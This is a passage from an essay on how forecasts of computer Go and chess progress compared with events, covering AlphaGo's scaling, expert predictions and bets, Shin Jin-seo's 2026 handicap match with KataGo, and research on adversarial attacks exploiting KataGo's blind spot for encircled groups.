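These figures depend heavily on the scale. On Wedd's scale, Crazy Stone was only about one stone weaker than Fan Hui. Silver and colleagues rated it 979 points below him, which is more than four stones at 230 points each. A stone may be worth more points among professionals, who waste less of an advantage, and the programs in Silver's tournament had only five seconds a move. Handicap games may also have made the older programs look stronger than they were. A player in the forum thread *Takemiya versus Zen19 on March 17* (2012) thought that Zen's style suited such games very well. If the Elo figures are nearer the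 truth, the gap in 2012 was wider than four stones and AlphaGo's leap was larger. In that case, the forecast of 2016 was right partly because two errors cancelled. Programs had further to go than the forecast assumed, but they covered most of the distance in a few months at the end.

Brundage argued that AlphaGo looked more sudden than it was because people were comparing a huge project with very small ones. He proposed correcting for hardware, staff and data. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, while he could find no other Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs. Between 15 and 20 people built AlphaGo, compared with one or two for Facebook's DarkForest, and Grace had found that most Go programs came from individuals, pairs or university groups. AlphaGo also learned from a large collection of KGS games. Brundage thought it was perhaps a few years ahead of the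 uncorrected trend, but that it had not obviously departed from the trend once these differences were taken into account.

His best evidence is DeepMind's own test of how AlphaGo's strength varied with its hardware. The version with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor rated about 2,200 and the largest version well over 3,000, so hardware alone had taken the same program from amateur to professional strength. He also extended this relationship to the longer thinking times of the coming match and got a rating of around 3,500, roughly Lee Sedol's level. AlphaGo won, but DeepMind had improved the program in the meantime, so the result is only a weak test of his projection.

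Most of AlphaGo's gain from extra hardware came on a single machine, where going from one graphics processor to eight raised its rating from about 2,200 to 2,890. The cluster that played Fan Hui had more than twenty times as many processors as that machine but added only about 250 points, though this split is approximate because the tests used different time limits. The single machine was about equal to Fan and more than 900 points above Crazy Stone. Even the version with one graphics processor, which Brundage describes as only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone, led it by some 270 points, enough to win about five games in six. Crazy Stone used no graphics processors. AlphaGo gained so much from its first few because it had neural networks to run on them, so it makes little sense to subtract their effect as if it were separate from the method.

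The correction for data also seems less justified in hindsight, because other teams had trained networks on KGS games in 2014 and AlphaGo Zero later learned without any human games. The correction for staff is easier to defend, since a large, expert team probably found the method sooner than one person working alone would have.

Zen's later history helps to separate the effect of the method from that of the resources. When Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's main programmers, announced the paper on a mailing list in January 2016, Hideki Kato of the Zen team praised both the value network and the "surprising power of the cloud" in his reply. His team then built its own value network. By August, according to the forum thread *Zen19K 8d* (2016), Zen had reached 8 dan on KGS, using one server with four graphics cards. By November the team was showing a graph on which Zen's rank had jumped from 7 dan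 to 10 dan. Zen's results against the professional Chou Chun-hsun also improved. In August 2016 Chou gave a two-stone handicap to a version of Zen that had no value network or graphics processor, and won. In July 2017 he lost two even games to Zen. Earlier that year Zen had played three leading professionals, one each from China, Korea and Japan, and beaten one of them.

So a small team with a published method and modest hardware came close to the top professionals about a year after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Without DeepMind's huge cluster, machines would probably have passed the top professionals months later, rather than many years later. The method mattered more, and it was already improving other programs before DeepMind published. Brundage notes that DarkForest had gained two or three grades in a few months by using neural networks.

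Yamashita (2020) later described the history in similar terms. *CGOS max rating graph* charts the highest ratings on CGOS, a server where Go programs play each other. He saw slow progress from 2006 to 2012, then a big jump with deep learning. The chart can't show how abrupt the jump was, because the server was closed from 2012 to 2015. But its shape is very different from the straight line on which he apparently based the forecast he made in 2011.

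Grace's average of a stone a year covers three decades in which progress stalled and then restarted when somebody found a better method, most notably in 2006. The average doesn't explain why programs improved, so extending it from 2012 meant assuming that somebody would find another better method in time. That was reasonable given the history, but riskier than the smooth line suggests. If neural networks had arrived five years later, the same forecast would have failed, and the earlier data would not have shown why.

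### What a single rating hides

A rank averages over skills that may be improving at very different speeds. Huang and Müller describe the programs of 2013 as much stronger at local fighting and at judging positions than at handling several fights at once. Three years earlier, Teytaud had given Shotwell a similar list of weaknesses that also included capturing races.

This can mislead a forecaster. Suppose a program's rank is the average of two skills. Its judgement in quiet positions improves by two stones a year and its handling of multiple fights doesn't improve, so its rank rises by one stone a year. If its judgement then reaches the method's limit, the rank stops rising, which a forecaster could not have predicted from the rank's past values. If a new method later adds eight stones to its handling of multiple fights, the rank jumps by four. The resulting curve looks much like the one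 for Go between 2009 and 2016.

The average also depends on the opponent. In 1998 Jean-Loup Gailly, a 5 kyu amateur, gave Handtalk a twenty-stone handicap and beat it. Taken at face value, the result puts the program at about 24 kyu, close to a beginner, only months after it had earned a rating of 6 kyu against the trainee professionals. Gailly had the commercial version, which may have been weaker, but Wedd gave more weight to the many games Gailly had spent learning its faults, whereas the trainees had played it only once or twice. Wedd thought Monte Carlo programs were harder to exploit this way because their play is partly random, so an opponent cannot count on them to repeat a blunder.

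Board size changes the result as well. In June 2011, ten professionals played MoGoTW, a version of MoGo, on very small boards. They won 21 of 30 games on the 9 by 9 board and lost all 20 on the 7 by 7 board, where a program can calculate much more of the game. On the full board, programs still needed a handicap of about five or six stones against professionals. A forecaster who looked at only one of these 2011 results could have concluded that programs were already superhuman, nearly level or years behind.

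Measurements of separate skills were available and would have helped. Huang and Müller had already found that extra simulations often did nothing for a program's weakest skills, which was a good reason to expect less from faster machines than Zen's rise had suggested. Between 2013 and the end of 2014, programs became much better at predicting expert moves, while the handicap they needed against professionals stayed at four stones. Neither finding gives a date, but together they showed, almost a year before the match with Fan Hui, that the old method was reaching its limits and a new one was improving quickly.

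## Forecasts from expert opinion and bets

Most people who forecast when machines would win at chess or Go relied on their experience of the programs or the game rather than calculation, and a few bet money on their forecasts. The table compares their forecasts with the dates of Deep Blue's win in May 1997 and AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in March 2016. Using the date of Ke Jie's defeat instead would take a year off the error of the Go forecasts that were too late.

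| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, AI pioneer | 1957 | Computer is chess champion by 1967 | 30 years too early |
| John McCarthy and Donald Michie, AI researchers | 1968 | Program beats David Levy at chess by 1978 | More than 5 years too early |
| David Levy, chess master | 1968 | No program beats him in a match by 1978 | Correct |
| Ken Thompson, builder of the chess machine Belle | about 1980 | Computer beats the chess champion in 2011 | 14 years too late |
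| Piet Hut, astrophysicist | 1997 | Computer wins at Go in perhaps a hundred years | 81 years too late |
| Players of an online betting game | 1997 | 60% chance of a computer Go champion before 2020 | On the right side |
| John Tromp, amateur Go player | 1997 | No program beats him in a match before 2011 | Correct |
| David Levy | until 2015 | Computer is Go champion around 2035 | 19 years too late |
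| One man in an audience of computer scientists | 2012 | Computer wins at Go in under ten years | Correct |
| Rémi Coulom, author of Crazy Stone | 2014 | Program wins without a handicap in "maybe ten years" | 8 years too late |
| Michael Bowling, games researcher | early 2015 | Superhuman Go program within five years | Correct |
| Voters on a Go forum | June 2015 | Programs reach 9 dan in 2025 (median) | 9 years too late |

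All four correct forecasts only set a limit on the date, which is easier than naming a year. Every forecast in the table that named a year for Go missed by at least eight years, while Hsu's hardware forecast and Yamashita's trend line both came within about a year.

### Simon, Levy and the chess champion

Simon made his forecast in a talk he wrote with his colleague Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts from it. Simon told operations researchers that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. He also expected a computer to prove an important new theorem and to write music that critics would value.

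Simon's reason was that researchers had begun to work out how people solve problems for which no efficient procedure exists, and could program computers to do the same. He and Newell had already written a program with J. C. Shaw that proved mathematical theorems. Simon warned that successful programs were still very few, and the chess programs of the day played only at a rudimentary level. He was extrapolating from success at one task to success at another.

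This optimism was common among the first AI researchers. According to a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, quoted by Muehlhauser (2016) in his study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, the founders believed that a few principles lay behind all intelligent behavior and that chess was as good a place as any to find them. According to another history he quotes, most of the founders thought their ignorance of how people think was a minor problem that a few years' work would solve. If both beliefs had been true, a ten-year forecast might have been reasonable. But attempts to imitate human play stalled far below the champion's level, and Deep Blue won without reasoning like a person.

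Simon never withdrew the forecast. In September 1998, sixteen months after Kasparov's defeat, he answered a request for its source. In the exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. His assessment is hard to agree with for chess, where the wait was four times as long as he had forecast.

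Levy bet against this kind of optimism. In 1968, when he was Scottish champion, he wagered £500 with McCarthy that no program would beat him within ten years. Michie, their host, took on half of McCarthy's side of the bet, according to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982). Levy recalls in his HuffPost article that the stake was more than half his yearly salary. He won, then won a second bet covering five more years.

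Levy was less consistent than his bets suggest. In about 1973 he wrote that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction, and he doubted that any program would become an International Master, the title below grandmaster, before 2000. By 1979 he was "absolutely sure" that a computer would one day be world champion. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* reprints the interview with Omni magazine in which he explained the change. A program's positional sacrifice at a 1974 tournament had impressed him, but he still thought programs lacked the "sixth sense" for what a position requires. The best programs examined up to two million positions per move, while a master examined perhaps fifty. Levy expected computers to become a hundred thousand or a million times faster within a decade, and he thought this would be enough.

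Levy understood by 1979 that a computer's lead in calculation could outweigh its deficit in judgement, as it did in 1997. But his forecasts of the date still varied. In 1986 his extrapolation pointed to the 1990s, and in 1989 he gave 2014.

### The thousand-dollar Go bet

In 1997 Darren Cook, a software developer, asked Go programmers and others when a program would first reach 1 dan. According to *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, he also asked when programs would beat world champions. Tromp, then a Dutch 1 kyu, thought the answers were optimistic and wondered whether people would bet $1,000 on them. He offered to bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, and Cook accepted.

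The people Cook asked may have overestimated how strong programs already were. According to computer-go.info's account of the bet, the best programs of 1997 were around 1 kyu, one grade below the target. But Handtalk's handicap games that year implied about 6 kyu, six grades below. Programs improved by an average of 0.7 stones a year between Handtalk and Zen. At that rate, a one-grade gap would take about a year and a half to close, and a six-grade gap about eight and a half years.

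Cook waited until the last four days before the deadline to play the match. By then Tromp was a European 2 dan, two grades stronger than when he made the bet. The original terms allowed any hardware Cook could bring to the playing site. The two men later agreed to limit its price to about $5,000, and then to let Cook use a remote computer from the third game onward. Cook could not use Zen, probably the strongest program, because its author had said it would not take part. Tromp won 4–0 against Many Faces of Go, a program by David Fotland. In a forum poll before the match, *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010), 22 of 36 voters picked Tromp and 7 picked the computer.

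Zen played Tromp in January 2012, in a best-of-five match announced in American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012). Tromp played over the KGS server and lost 3–1. In another forum poll, *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet* (hyperpape, 2012), 24 of 39 voters chose Zen, and 3–1 was the most popular score. They favored Zen even though it was to run on a single PC with two processors, which its creator reportedly thought would make it half a stone to a stone weaker than usual.

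Tromp therefore won a thirteen-year bet with about a year to spare. He might have lost even in 2010 if Cook had been able to use Zen, which already held a dan rank on KGS. Nick Wedd, who directed the match, wrote beforehand that Zen's rank implied it ought to beat Tromp. But he cautioned that people on KGS rarely played Zen more than twice, while an opponent preparing for a match could practice against a program and learn its faults.

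Tromp would have won the bet whether programs fell just short or needed another fifty years, so his win does not show that the people Cook asked were far wrong. The forum voters had a much easier task because they knew the players' ranks and were forecasting only days or weeks ahead.

### The show of hands in June 2012

Five months after Tromp's defeat, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) marked the centenary of Alan Turing's birth with a conference in San Francisco. Thirty-three of the 39 living winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, attended, along with about 1,050 other people (Communications of the ACM, 2012). Thompson was one of the winners, and the official program lists him on a Friday afternoon panel about computer systems (ACM, 2012).

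Thompson gave a very pessimistic opinion of the prospects for Go, after telling a story about chess as a warning against optimism. At a world computer chess championship around 1980, someone asked the participants when a machine would beat the human champion. Everyone but Thompson was very optimistic, and he said 2011. His date was fourteen years too late, so any participant who named a year from 1984 to 2010 came closer than he did.

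The moderator asked the audience how long it would take machines to beat top professionals at Go, starting at about ninety years and working down. Some people raised their hands at the high numbers, others at fifty, and a fair number at ten. Only one man raised his hand for "less than ten", and the audience laughed. He cited recent progress in areas such as the analysis of facial expressions, and said he simply believed that the problem would be solved. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol three years and nine months later.

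People who have watched the recording disagree about what a raised hand meant. "Ninety years" could mean within ninety years or about ninety years from now. Everyone who raised a hand at fifty was right if it meant "within", since AlphaGo won well within fifty years, but wrong by more than four decades if it meant "about". New hands went up at fifty, which suggests that at least some people took it to mean "about", because anyone who expected a win within fifty years would also have expected one within ninety.

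The same confusion could explain why the man was alone at the end. Someone who expected a win in ten years or less might have raised a hand at ten and then lowered it, thinking that "less than ten" meant much sooner. Many people never raised a hand, perhaps because they expected computers never to win or didn't want to guess in public. Counting down from ninety and Thompson's story probably also pushed the answers later.

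The episode is therefore poor evidence that leading computer scientists expected machines to take decades to beat top Go professionals. It does suggest that few of them were willing to forecast a win within ten years in front of their colleagues, although Zen had beaten Takemiya with a four-stone handicap three months earlier. The audience came from every branch of computer science, so most of them probably didn't follow Go programs closely enough to know about that game.

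### Why so many Go forecasts were too late

The longest forecast appeared in The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), about two months after Deep Blue's victory. Hut thought it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". People often cite this as an expert view, but Hut was an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study who enjoyed the game.

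Fotland, who did write Go programs, gave the newspaper no date. He called brute-force search worthless for Go and said a programmer had to make a program "play smart like a person". His own program recognized about 1,100 patterns and some 200 strategic ideas, such as attacking a weak group, and used them to narrow roughly 200 legal moves to between 5 and 10. Programmers had to write all of this knowledge by hand. If matching a professional meant writing down everything a professional knows, a century was not an absurd guess.

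Three weeks after the article, Hal Finney (1997) reported in *Re: Computers and games* that players on the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game, put the chance of a computer Go champion before 2020 at about 60%. He took this to mean that they did not expect one soon. Their odds look good in hindsight. If they thought the chance was the same every year, 60% by 2020 implies even odds by about 2014. More plausibly, they thought the chance would rise as computers improved, which puts even odds between 2014 and 2020. A single price from a betting game is weak evidence of skill, but it was available at the time and was much better than Hut's guess.

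Levy gave the clearest argument for a late date. Strong Go players often say that one side is ahead because its stones have better "shape", but they cannot define shape or quantify it. Levy asked how programmers could make rapid progress if they couldn't get this knowledge from the experts. He had correctly predicted that no program would win a match against a professional by 1994, and he then repeatedly said that programs would not reach world championship level until about 2035.

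His premise was true, and it still is. But AlphaGo's policy network learned from the moves in millions of recorded positions, which carry the experts' judgement whether or not the experts can explain it. Levy had treated judgement as something that a program could acquire only if a person first put it into words. By 2012 there was already some evidence against this, since Monte Carlo programs had reached strong amateur level with far less written knowledge than they would have needed under the older approach. (They did use some. The first version of MoGo had a handful of patterns and a few rules of thumb, and Zen had a good deal more.)

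Simon and the Go pessimists both thought that a program would have to think like a person to win, but their forecasts erred in opposite directions. Simon expected programmers to manage this within a few years, so his date was far too early. Forty years later people knew how hard it had proved, and those who still thought Go required it chose dates far too late. In *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, a programmer admits to having held a version of this belief. He had thought that building a strong Go program might amount to learning how human thought works, and Zen's success disappointed him.

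Levy is a partial exception, because he had abandoned this belief about chess by 1979. He saw that faster search could make up for the missing sixth sense. He also saw that search would not be enough in Go, but he did not allow for the possibility that a program might learn the sixth sense from examples.

People closer to the programs had a better reason for caution. In *Provocative Question*, Althofer asked a Go forum in March 2012 when professionals would need a handicap against programs. He said several developers of Monte Carlo programs had expected the method to reach its limit rather soon. He had believed them, but Zen's wins that month had left him unsure. One player replied that solid professional strength would need a new approach, because nobody had a good way to evaluate positions. Another put the first win over a professional in an even game about ten years away, which was six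 and a half years too late. Progress did slow after 2012, as the developers had expected, and a new approach was needed, as the first player had said, but neither prediction indicated how soon that approach would arrive.

After a match in 2014, a reporter for Wired asked Coulom when a program would win without a handicap. He replied, "I think maybe ten years," and added that he did not like to make predictions. Ten years was a fair estimate for the method he knew best, whose results against professionals had not improved for two years. The reporter suggested that even this might be too optimistic. Infoproc's blog post *The Mystery of Go* (2014) reprints Coulom's answer. A reader asked in the comments whether anyone had tried combining deep neural networks with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own play. The reader thought this would be interesting but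 did not expect it to match the best programs. Seventeen months later, AlphaGo used this combination, together with search, to beat Fan Hui.

The size of the effort also mattered. Levy blamed his error on not foreseeing that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, would take up computer Go. Another reader of the Infoproc post guessed ten years but called the date hard to predict because so little money went into the research. Coulom wrote Go programs alone, so his forecast of ten years may have applied only to people working alone. Nobody asked him what he would expect if a large company put a team on the problem.

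### Did experts really say ten years?

When DeepMind announced its win over Fan Hui, it reported that experts had thought such a result was at least a decade away. Brundage objected that he knew of no rigorous attempt to find out what experts thought. He believed the claim rested on a few selected opinions, especially Coulom's.

He could name experts who had expected it sooner. At a large AI conference in early 2015, he had asked Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long a superhuman Go program would take. Bowling said five years at most. Alex Champandard, who works on AI for games, said that specialists at a gathering around the same time generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. Before the announcement, Brundage and others had also written publicly that Coulom was too pessimistic.

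His examples are as selective as the ones he criticized, though they show that experts disagreed. The ten-year view seems to have been common, at least among Go players. In a June 2015 forum poll, *when do you think computers 9 dan?* (phillip1882, 2015), 18 of the 21 voters chose 2025 or later. The other three chose 2020, but that was the earliest option, so nobody could have picked the right year. Toby Manning, who refereed the match with Fan Hui, had expected Fan to win, and he remembered a general feeling among players that professional strength was "another 10 years or so" away. It is much less clear what AI researchers as a group believed, because no one had surveyed them.

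A forecast on Metaculus, a site where members give probabilities for future events, can't be used as evidence of what forecasters expected in December 2015. The question, titled *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (Adrian, 2015), opened on 22 December 2015, when AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui but the result was still secret. The site reports that 131 forecasters gave a probability of 90%, and the question resolved as yes in March. But it stayed open until 1 March, almost five weeks after DeepMind announced the result. Anyone who forecast in those weeks knew that a program had already beaten a professional and was about to play Lee Sedol.

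Experts quoted in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* still disagreed after the announcement, six weeks before the match in Seoul. Hajin Lee gave each side a 50% chance. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had underestimated chess machines in 1991, said he would bet on Lee Sedol. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy without much experience, and noted that Deep Blue and its predecessors had taken eight years to go from beating grandmasters to beating Kasparov. He thought AlphaGo might reach the top within a year or two.

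Outsiders could judge AlphaGo only by its October games. Just before the match, Brundage thought AlphaGo had a very good chance, partly because Hassabis seemed confident and would have known how the current version scored against the one that had played Fan.

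## What humans still did better after losing

After 2017, no human could expect to win an even game against the best Go programs by ordinary play. But people were still better at some parts of Go and chess, and a few of those advantages have lasted. The most recent evidence comes from a handicap match in Seoul in July 2026, and the most surprising from experiments in which players far weaker than any professional beat superhuman programs.

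### Shin Jin-seo's match with KataGo

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu released in 2019. KataGo learns from games against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did, but it also estimates the score in points. Shin received two handicap stones, a head start of about 18 points. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin chose the handicap himself. Shin said that people cannot beat a program in an even game, and that three stones would have made him the favorite.

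Shin had five hours per game plus a 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *인간 승리···신진서, AI 카타고에 두 점 접바둑 1패 후 2승 ‘역전 우승’* reports that KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that the organizers stopped it from calculating while Shin was thinking. Shin won the match 2–1. The dates and margins below come from International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, except for the score at Shin's resignation, which is a computer estimate that Son quotes.

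| Game | Result | Points Shin lost from his 18.5-point start |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Shin resigned after 245 moves, 28.8 points behind | 47.3 |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points after 290 moves | 14 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points after 221 moves | 7 |

Shin had planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead. In the first game, KataGo's second move approached a corner from an unusual distance. Shin thought the move lost KataGo about a point, but it also made his month of preparation useless. He kept his lead until move 103, when he tried to split two groups of White's stones. The estimates then favored White for the first time, and KataGo later captured five of his stones in the lower right.

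In the second game, Shin followed a known opening sequence for more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. At move 102 he cut a large white group in two and survived the fight that followed. Korea JoongAng Daily quotes him as saying he would not have made the cut if he had been short of time.

The third game had no large battle. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on it, said Shin knowingly accepted a small loss in the upper right to keep the position simple (Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*).

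KataGo outscored Shin in all three games, so the match doesn't suggest that he could win on even terms. He could trade points for safety only because he started with 18, so the seven points he lost in the third game don't show that he was close, even though White normally receives about that many for moving second. In Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨*, Shin says that defending would be unlikely to win an even game and that he would have to return to his usual fighting style.

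### Did KataGo play at full strength?

Nate Morse, an American Go teacher who streams commentary, believes KataGo was less aggressive than it should have been. He told the game designer Frank Lantz in an August 2026 interview that some of its handicap features had been "tuned down a little bit". KataGo's developers trained its mode for giving handicaps on games between copies of the program that were allowed different amounts of search. In this mode, KataGo chooses moves that an opponent with less search would probably answer wrongly. Outside this mode, it looks for the best move against an equally strong opponent, which is a poor way to catch up from 18 points behind.

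Morse talked a good deal with Wu during the match, so he may well have known the settings. Shin's impression also fits, since he told The Korea Times that a program does not take desperate risks even when it is losing. The main evidence on the other side is KataGo's strange second move in the first game, which looked to Morse like a result of the handicap mode. He called the move "astoundingly unlikely" without that mode and had no explanation for it.

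The time limit probably mattered less. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that KataGo could search 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. Shin said in an interview a week after the match that this was enough for the program to find its preferred move every time (Seoul Shinmun, *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다*, 2026). But according to Morse, people who ran KataGo at home with much more search got some different moves.

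### How many stones apart?

Estimates of the gap before the match varied widely. Some analysts thought even a six-stone handicap might be necessary, according to The Korea Times, and many experts would have counted a single win for Shin as a success. Morse gives a more direct measure, reporting that FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, regularly gives professionals two stones in casual online games at a minute a move and wins about 90% of those games.

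If Shin had a 10% chance of winning each game, he would win at least two of three in about one match in 36. At 30%, he would do so in about one match in five. The result suggests that, at these settings and with hours to think, he was closer to KataGo than most professionals are to FineArt. But three games are too few to show that two stones made the match fair. Shin told Seoul Shinmun that he had never won with two stones in practice, even against weaker settings of KataGo. After the match he still would not say that he could beat it consistently.

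Ratings give a much larger gap. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero 1,446 points above the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. At 230 points a stone, that is more than six stones, and KataGo is probably stronger than AlphaGo Zero. Shin is very unlikely to be four stones better than Lee Sedol was in 2016, so the conversion from points to stones must fail at this level.

A likely reason is that the best programs have little room left to improve. Morse thinks KataGo is within one full stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play, because games between top programs are so close. A two-stone handicap is worth only one and a half full stones. If Shin needs that much against KataGo, and KataGo would need at most one stone against a perfect player, then Shin is at most two and a half stones from perfect play. Go players used to guess that a top professional would need three. Ratings can still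 rise, because a program that reliably finishes two points ahead wins nearly every game.

A forecaster who used 230 points a stone to predict when programs would give champions six stones may therefore have been predicting something impossible. People also improved during these years. Park thinks professionals would have struggled even with three stones if they had not spent a decade learning from programs.

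### Who calculated better?

In 1997, Deep Blue calculated far better than Kasparov but judged positions worse. Morse thinks the 2026 match reversed this, with Shin better at reading in all three games and KataGo winning points because it could tell more accurately which of several good outcomes was best. Shin might find two ways to play that each left him seven to nine points ahead, but he could not reliably tell which was better.

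This is one commentator's opinion, and the evidence for its two halves is very different. Shin's account supports the half about judgement. In the second game he was seven or eight points ahead when he chose a risky move, and he told Seoul Shinmun that he would have played more safely if he had known how far ahead he was. The strength of KataGo's network without search, when it chooses moves without looking ahead, is further evidence. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, put it at about the level of one of Europe's hundred best players.

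The claim about calculation is much weaker. Shin did win a complicated fight in the second game. But the long opening sequence shows his memory, as Morse acknowledges, and he lost the first game because of a mistake in a fight. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* attributes that loss to a miscalculated move in the lower right. Shin's strategy also counts against Morse's view. A player who trusted his own reading more than the program's would have looked for fights, but Shin avoided them. He said that when he had fought back in practice, KataGo had sometimes overtaken him early. Morse also describes a game between two copies of KataGo in which the program had anticipated, fifty moves ahead, a tactical move that he had missed completely.

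A fairer test would give Shin and KataGo a set of fights with known outcomes, then a set of quiet positions with known scores. The two skills would still be hard to separate in KataGo, because its network's evaluations determine which lines the search examines. If the network wrongly rates a group as safe, the search may never reach the moves that capture it.

### A blind spot about encircled groups

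Wang and colleagues found a weakness of this kind by training a program solely to beat KataGo. Their attacker repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could plan around KataGo's actual mistakes, whereas a normal program assumes that its opponent plays as well as it does. The attacker never saw the network's internal settings. It started by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

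The first attacker won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the strict scoring rules used for computer play. This worked 99.9% of the time against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version.

They trained a second attacker against the repaired program, and it found a much deeper flaw. The attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, a human would easily see the trap and avoid it.

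The second attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, a setting that Wang and colleagues consider well above the level of the best humans. When KataGo searched 10 million positions a move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs because it plays ordinary Go badly. Training it took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

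People could use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the attacker's games. Playing without computer help, he then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on the KGS server. He even won after giving it nine handicap stones. Other players have beaten Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt the same way, so the flaw is not unique to KataGo.

AlphaGo may well have had the same flaw, but DeepMind never released it for outsiders to test. If it did, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie lost partly because nobody had found the flaw yet. The additive rule, under which a lead in one skill makes up for a deficit in another, held in those matches because neither man knew how to steer the game toward the program's weakest skill. The ring attack lets a player do this, so that one weak skill decides the result.

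### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions containing rings. By the following May, the original attacker had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 positions a move, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of repair in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was Wu's, with more training and a wider range of positions. In the second, they alternately trained the defender to beat the latest attacker and the attacker to beat the new defender, for nine rounds. In the third, they replaced the usual convolutional network with a transformer, in case the flaw came from the way convolutional networks process the board in small patches. Each repaired program then faced a newly trained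 attacker that used some form of ring.

| Repair | Positions the defender searched per move | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

After the arms race, the defender could beat every attacker it had met before the last round, but it had not learned to recognize rings in general. To a person, the new rings looked much like the old ones and were no harder to defend against. The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, since a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that both copies misjudge in the same way.

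They also found an attack that needs no ring. It gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stops it from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move, but did worse when KataGo searched more deeply.

The repairs did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the final arms-race defender when the defender searched 512 positions a move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Against the unrepaired KataGo, an attack that worked when it searched few positions soon also worked when it searched many.

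Accounts of whether the weakness has been fixed differ mainly in what they count as a fix. Morse says that the obvious ring attacks no longer work and played no part in Shin's wins, but he believes that many less obvious weaknesses remain. Wu, in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because a ring can combine with other features of a fight in too many ways to cover by adding examples. Both are probably right. A person who copies the 2022 attack will most likely lose to a current KataGo, but a team with enough computing power could probably train another attacker that wins.

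### Fortresses in chess

Chess programs also long misjudged fortresses, positions that the stronger side cannot break into. In 2017 an institute founded by the physicist Roger Penrose publicized an extreme example. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns against White's four pawns, a lead worth about 29 pawns by the usual count. But Black's queen, rooks and king are stuck behind blocked pawns, so only the bishops can move. All three bishops are confined to dark squares, and White's pawns are all on light squares. White draws by keeping the king on light squares.

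A person who notices the colors of the squares can see that this is a draw without calculating any lines. Conventional engines rated Black as winning easily. Searching deeper didn't help much, because Black was still 29 pawns ahead at the end of every line. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, but that is 100 plies away, far beyond the depth to which Deep Blue searched every line.

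People could still judge some positions, such as fortresses, better than machines long after 1997, but this advantage won them few games because such positions are uncommon and a player has to reach one against an opponent that calculates better. The advantage has also shrunk, since newer networks such as Monroe's chess transformer can recognize at least some fortresses.

### People working with engines

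For some years, a person with an engine could beat an engine alone, as we would expect if people still judged some positions better. In his 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books, *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov described a 2005 tournament on the website Playchess that allowed any combination of people and computers. Teams of people and machines outplayed the strongest machines, including Hydra. The winners were two American amateurs with three ordinary computers. Kasparov thought their skill at directing the engines to look deeply into the right positions had outweighed both the chess knowledge of grandmasters and the faster hardware of other entrants.

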